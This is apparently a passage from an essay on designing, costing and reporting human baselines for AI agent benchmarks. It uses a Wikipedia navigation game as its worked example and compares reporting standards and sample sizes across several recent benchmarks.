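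Puzzles that require a detour can reveal whether an agent is greedy, meaning that it always picks the link that looks most similar to the target. In these puzzles, that link does not help, and the shortest route starts with a page that seems unrelated. A researcher can find them by running a greedy program on many puzzles and keeping those it fails despite a short path. The agent should also play ordinary puzzles whose shortest paths are the same length. If it does equally well on both, it is using more than similarity. It might still be following a rule of thumb such as "go to a hub first", so some of the detour puzzles should have shortest routes that avoid hubs.

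Blocking a route tests foresight more directly. Suppose a navigator usually goes from A to B to C to the target, and a slightly longer route from A goes to D first. Before the next game, the researcher announces that the link from C to the target no longer works. A navigator that plans should move straight to D. A greedy one will probably go to B again, because B looks as good as before, and notice the problem only at C. Both know about the blocked link, so missing information can't explain a difference in their first moves. The researcher should sometimes block a link that doesn't affect the route, to check that the navigator isn't just reacting to any announcement.

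Recovery is easier to compare when everyone has to recover from the same mistake. In ordinary games, weak navigators make more mistakes than strong ones, and different kinds of mistakes. A researcher could start people and agents in the middle of the same failed game, with the same list of visited pages. One of Gemini 3's loops between "Parthenon" and "Athens" would make a good starting point. The researcher would measure how often they reach the target and how soon they try something new. Some games should start from a sound position, because otherwise a navigator that always changes course would look good at recovering.

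All of these tests require complete routes, including undone clicks, from both people and agents. Researchers could then fit the same models to both sets of routes, including a greedy model whose preferences change during the game. If the greedy model predicted new moves as well as a model that searches ahead, the routes would not be evidence that the navigator had planned. WikiNav's published human results consist of three success rates, so researchers cannot use them for this comparison.

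## Running and reporting a better human trial

Many published human baselines leave out details that readers need to interpret them. In the *HumanVQA* audit of 101 reports, 28 of the 49 with a human baseline don't say how many people took part, and only one gives a time limit. These benchmarks ask questions about images and don't involve navigation, so the figures may differ for agents.

*HumanVQA* also shows how much the conditions matter. People answered the same 960 questions under four conditions. They got 67% right when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question only afterwards, and 81% right when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second. A reader who doesn't know the conditions of the original trials can't tell what their scores mean, even if the trials were well run.

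A smaller review, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), applied a checklist to ten popular tests for agents. One item is whether a test reports results from a non-AI baseline, such as people. WebArena, BIRD (database queries), Cybench (computer security) and MLE-bench (machine learning) meet it. SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified (both programming) and tau-bench (customer service) do not. Of these seven, only MLE-bench also reports statistical significance. WebArena's baseline is its five graduate students, so meeting the item shows only that a baseline exists.

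Recent baselines are often still small and loosely described. In *WorldAuditBench* (2026), agents explore a three-dimensional scene and report what is wrong with it. The human participants received the same information as the models and had up to ten minutes per task, with two people assigned to each. But the paper describes them only as "approximately ten" doctoral students in computer science.

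Even a well-described baseline may not be comparable with others. *VISTA* (2026) tests AI models on several visual tasks and takes its human scores from earlier studies, so an agent that matches those scores meets different standards on different tasks. For one set of games, the reference is the typical number of moves among players who finished a level. For another, it is the median score of everyone who played. For a set of visual puzzles, it is the average accuracy of 16 people with university degrees.

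### What a report should include

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for what AI developers should report when they test whether a model has dangerous chemical or biological knowledge. Each item has a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. The table lists the items on human baselines.

| Topic | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
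| Participants | Number and qualifications | How they were recruited, and any likely bias |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Margins of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How participants were motivated, time actually spent, and any problems |
| If there is no baseline | A reason, and another way to interpret the AI's score | Details supporting the reason, and the weaknesses of the alternative |

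Nogueira and Cho's account of the WikiNav trial gives the minimum necessary detail only for the results. They don't state the volunteers' qualifications or whether the volunteers could search within a page.

Nearly all of these items apply to navigation. The main exceptions concern secrecy and law, which are unlikely to matter for a Wikipedia game. McCaslin and colleagues let developers withhold dangerous details if they disclose those details to an independent body, and they accept export controls as a reason for not testing people. Cost can also be a valid reason for having no human baseline, but a developer who cites it should include an estimate. The developer could instead compare the agent with the shortest path through the hyperlink graph or with a program that clicks at random.

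A navigation report also needs details that STREAM doesn't mention: the move limit, the participants' practice, the order of the puzzles, and the rule for giving up. McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers only the quality of the report, so a badly designed trial could earn full credit.

Developers may not follow a published standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. Many of the recommended details appeared inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

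*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers decisions that researchers should make before a trial begins. Although it is about randomized experiments, much of its advice also suits a human baseline:

- **Pre-registration.** Researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. Afterwards they report any departures from it and say which analyses they had not planned.
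- **Exclusions.** The plan states who will be left out and why. The report gives the number excluded for each reason, and the results with and without them.
- **Baseline data.** Here the term means information about participants at the start, such as age, experience and performance on a trial task. Researchers collect it before the experiment can influence the answers.

The rule on exclusions matters most for small trials. If one of five volunteers does badly and the researcher then excludes that person for not trying, the average can rise by several points. The researcher may be right, but readers can't tell unless the rule was set in advance.

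### One trial from start to finish

A researcher might want to know how often adults can reach a named Wikipedia article within 30 clicks after a little practice, and whether a particular agent does better. Named targets are more practical than WikiNav's text queries, which take too long to read.

**Participants.** The researcher recruits 100 adults who read English fluently through a website for paid studies, with quotas for age and sex. An ethics board reviews the plan, and participants give informed consent. McKee found that only about 26% of the AI papers with human participants reported an ethics review and 18% reported consent. Participants then answer questions about their age, languages, use of Wikipedia and experience with the game.

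The researcher draws 120 puzzles at random from a fixed copy of Wikipedia, 40 each with a shortest path of three, four and five links. Five people and the agent attempt each puzzle. The agent also plays 1,000 other puzzles drawn the same way, to estimate its success rate more precisely.

**Interface.** People and the agent see the same article text and links, along with a list of the pages they have visited, and both can go back. If the software shortens the list of links for the agent, it does the same for people. Burnell and colleagues recommend matching conditions this way. Small differences can have large effects. In *HumanVQA*, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points when people had the original set of up to five answer options instead of two. People can also search within a page, because the agent processes all of its text.

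Each session lasts 90 minutes. Consent, questions and instructions take ten minutes, two practice puzzles take 15, and a break takes five. That leaves an hour for six scored puzzles of up to ten minutes each. The first three puzzles include one of each length, in random order, and so do the last three.

Participants can abandon a puzzle at any time, and the software prompts them for a reason. An abandoned puzzle counts as a failure in the main result, unless the software crashed. Nobody gets a replacement puzzle, so participants can't swap a hard one for an easier one.

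That last rule addresses a problem in a much larger study. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of short, unfamiliar games that players have to work out without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested 486 members of the public and paid them a fee plus $5 for each game they solved. A few participants rushed, dropping hard games to try more of the easy ones. The Foundation excluded their sessions and suspected they had misunderstood the bonus. It also counted a session as an attempt only if it had more than 30 actions, which presumably leaves out people who quit sooner.

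The software logs every click, including those the player later undoes, along with the time spent on each page, searches within pages and reasons for giving up. The researcher publishes the logs without the players' names.

Before the main trial, ten people who won't take part in it pilot the whole procedure. If nearly all of them succeed or nearly all fail, the researcher changes the mix of puzzles. The report includes the pilot's results, even if they are poor. The researcher then registers an analysis plan whose main comparison is between the overall success rates of people and the agent. The statistical model allows for differences among both people and puzzles. Comparisons by path length are secondary, because with 200 human trials at each length their margins of error would be about ten percentage points. The plan also fixes the number of participants, so the researcher can't stop recruiting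 when the result looks good.

At $20 an hour, the 100 participants would earn $3,000, plus $600 in bonuses if they win half their games at $2 per win. If the recruitment site charges a fee of one third on top of that, the total is $4,800. The pilot brings it to about $5,300. This leaves out the agent's costs and the researcher's time, and building the interface could easily cost more than paying the participants.

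The same 150 hours could go to five people instead. After the introduction, each would have time for up to 177 puzzles, spread over about 20 sessions. The table compares the two trials, assuming that people succeed half the time, that differences between puzzles account for 30% of the variation in results, and that all five people attempt the same puzzles. It uses two estimates of how much of the variation comes from differences between people.

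| | 100 people | Five people |
|---|---|---|
| Scored puzzles per person | 6 | 177 |
| Total scored trials | 600 | 885 |
| Independent trials they are worth, if people account for 10% of the variation | 222 | 45 |
| 95% interval around a score of 50% | 43% to 57% | 36% to 64% |
| Independent trials they are worth, if people account for 28% | 167 | 17 |
| 95% interval around a score of 50% | 42% to 58% | 29% to 71% |

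The five-person trial has nearly 300 more games but an interval two to three times as wide. At the lower estimate, the trial with more people would have a good chance of detecting a difference of nine percentage points between people and the agent, while the five-person trial would need a difference of about 20 points.

After 30 hours in the trial, the five would also have more than "a little practice", so their average would no longer measure how well people at that level play. The smaller trial would be the better choice for someone studying how people learn the game.

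### The objection that good baselines cost too much

For tasks that ordinary adults can do, the cost of paying people is modest compared with what developers spend on testing models. The ARC Prize Foundation paid participants $115 to $140 per session at a test centre in San Francisco. If each of the 486 participants came once, the fees totalled $56,000 to $68,000, plus bonuses. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of running a leading model on the full set of games at tens of thousands of dollars, so testing people cost about as much as testing a few models. The human results can also be reused for every later model as long as the games and rules stay the same.

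The objection is much stronger when a task needs experts or takes hours. In a sample passage for their standard, McCaslin and colleagues describe biologists earning $200 an hour before bonuses. At that rate, 150 hours would cost $30,000. Finding 100 suitable people might also be impossible.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI can build working agents for business tasks. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. Given the small sample, the paper appropriately calls each human attempt "a comparison point" rather than a model solution. However, participants could use an AI coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that built the agents in the comparison. The human scores therefore measure what people achieved with access to that model, not what they would achieve alone.

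Cost doesn't justify leaving out how many people took part or how long they had, because the researchers already know both and could report them in a sentence. Researchers who can afford to test only five people should still do so, but for a purpose that suits such a small sample.

### What a small trial can still do

The simplest use of a human trial is to show that a person can reach the target. One success proves this, as long as the software recorded it correctly. Failure proves much less, because even if a third of all people could solve a puzzle, five people chosen at random would all fail 13% of the time.

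Readers can mistake evidence that a task is solvable for a measure of typical human skill. *HumanVQA* compared its results with published human scores for three benchmarks, and it says those scores were intended only to show that the tasks could be solved. For V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published score is 99%. Participants in *HumanVQA* reached only 61% on a sample of V\* questions, even in the best condition. The original participants may have been able to zoom in or take more time. Whether a model that scores 80% is far below people or well above them therefore depends on which human score is used.

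*ARC-AGI-3* says that "humans can solve 100% of the environments", meaning its games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept only those that at least two of them completed. The claim therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, though a typical player might fail many of them. The same sentence says that leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026. That figure can't be compared directly with the human 100% because it measures efficiency and heavily penalizes extra moves. An AI that finishes a level in ten times as many moves as the human reference gets 1% for it.

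A few people can also find faulty tasks. When too few players completed a game, the Foundation looked at the levels where they dropped out and watched recordings to see what had confused them, and the developers then revised the game. Human testers can catch scoring errors too. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points. One careful person trying those 46 tasks would probably have noticed something wrong.

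Small trials are also good for learning how people approach a task. A researcher can ask five players to think aloud, then go through the recordings with them. If three of the players head for an article about a country whenever they are lost, that suggests a hypothesis to test on a larger set of routes, but it doesn't show that 60% of people navigate this way.

The wording of the result should match what the trial can support. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends naming the population, the task and the comparison, and saying that wider claims need more evidence. Here are two ways to describe the WikiNav result at hop limit 16:

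- **Overstated:** "Our agent is better than humans at navigating Wikipedia."
- **Defensible:** "Five volunteers with no training on the task and a two-hour limit found 5.0% of the targets, while an agent trained on 12 million example searches found 28.2%; people with more practice or time might do better."

The second sentence still lacks the number of queries the volunteers attempted, which only Nogueira and Cho could add.
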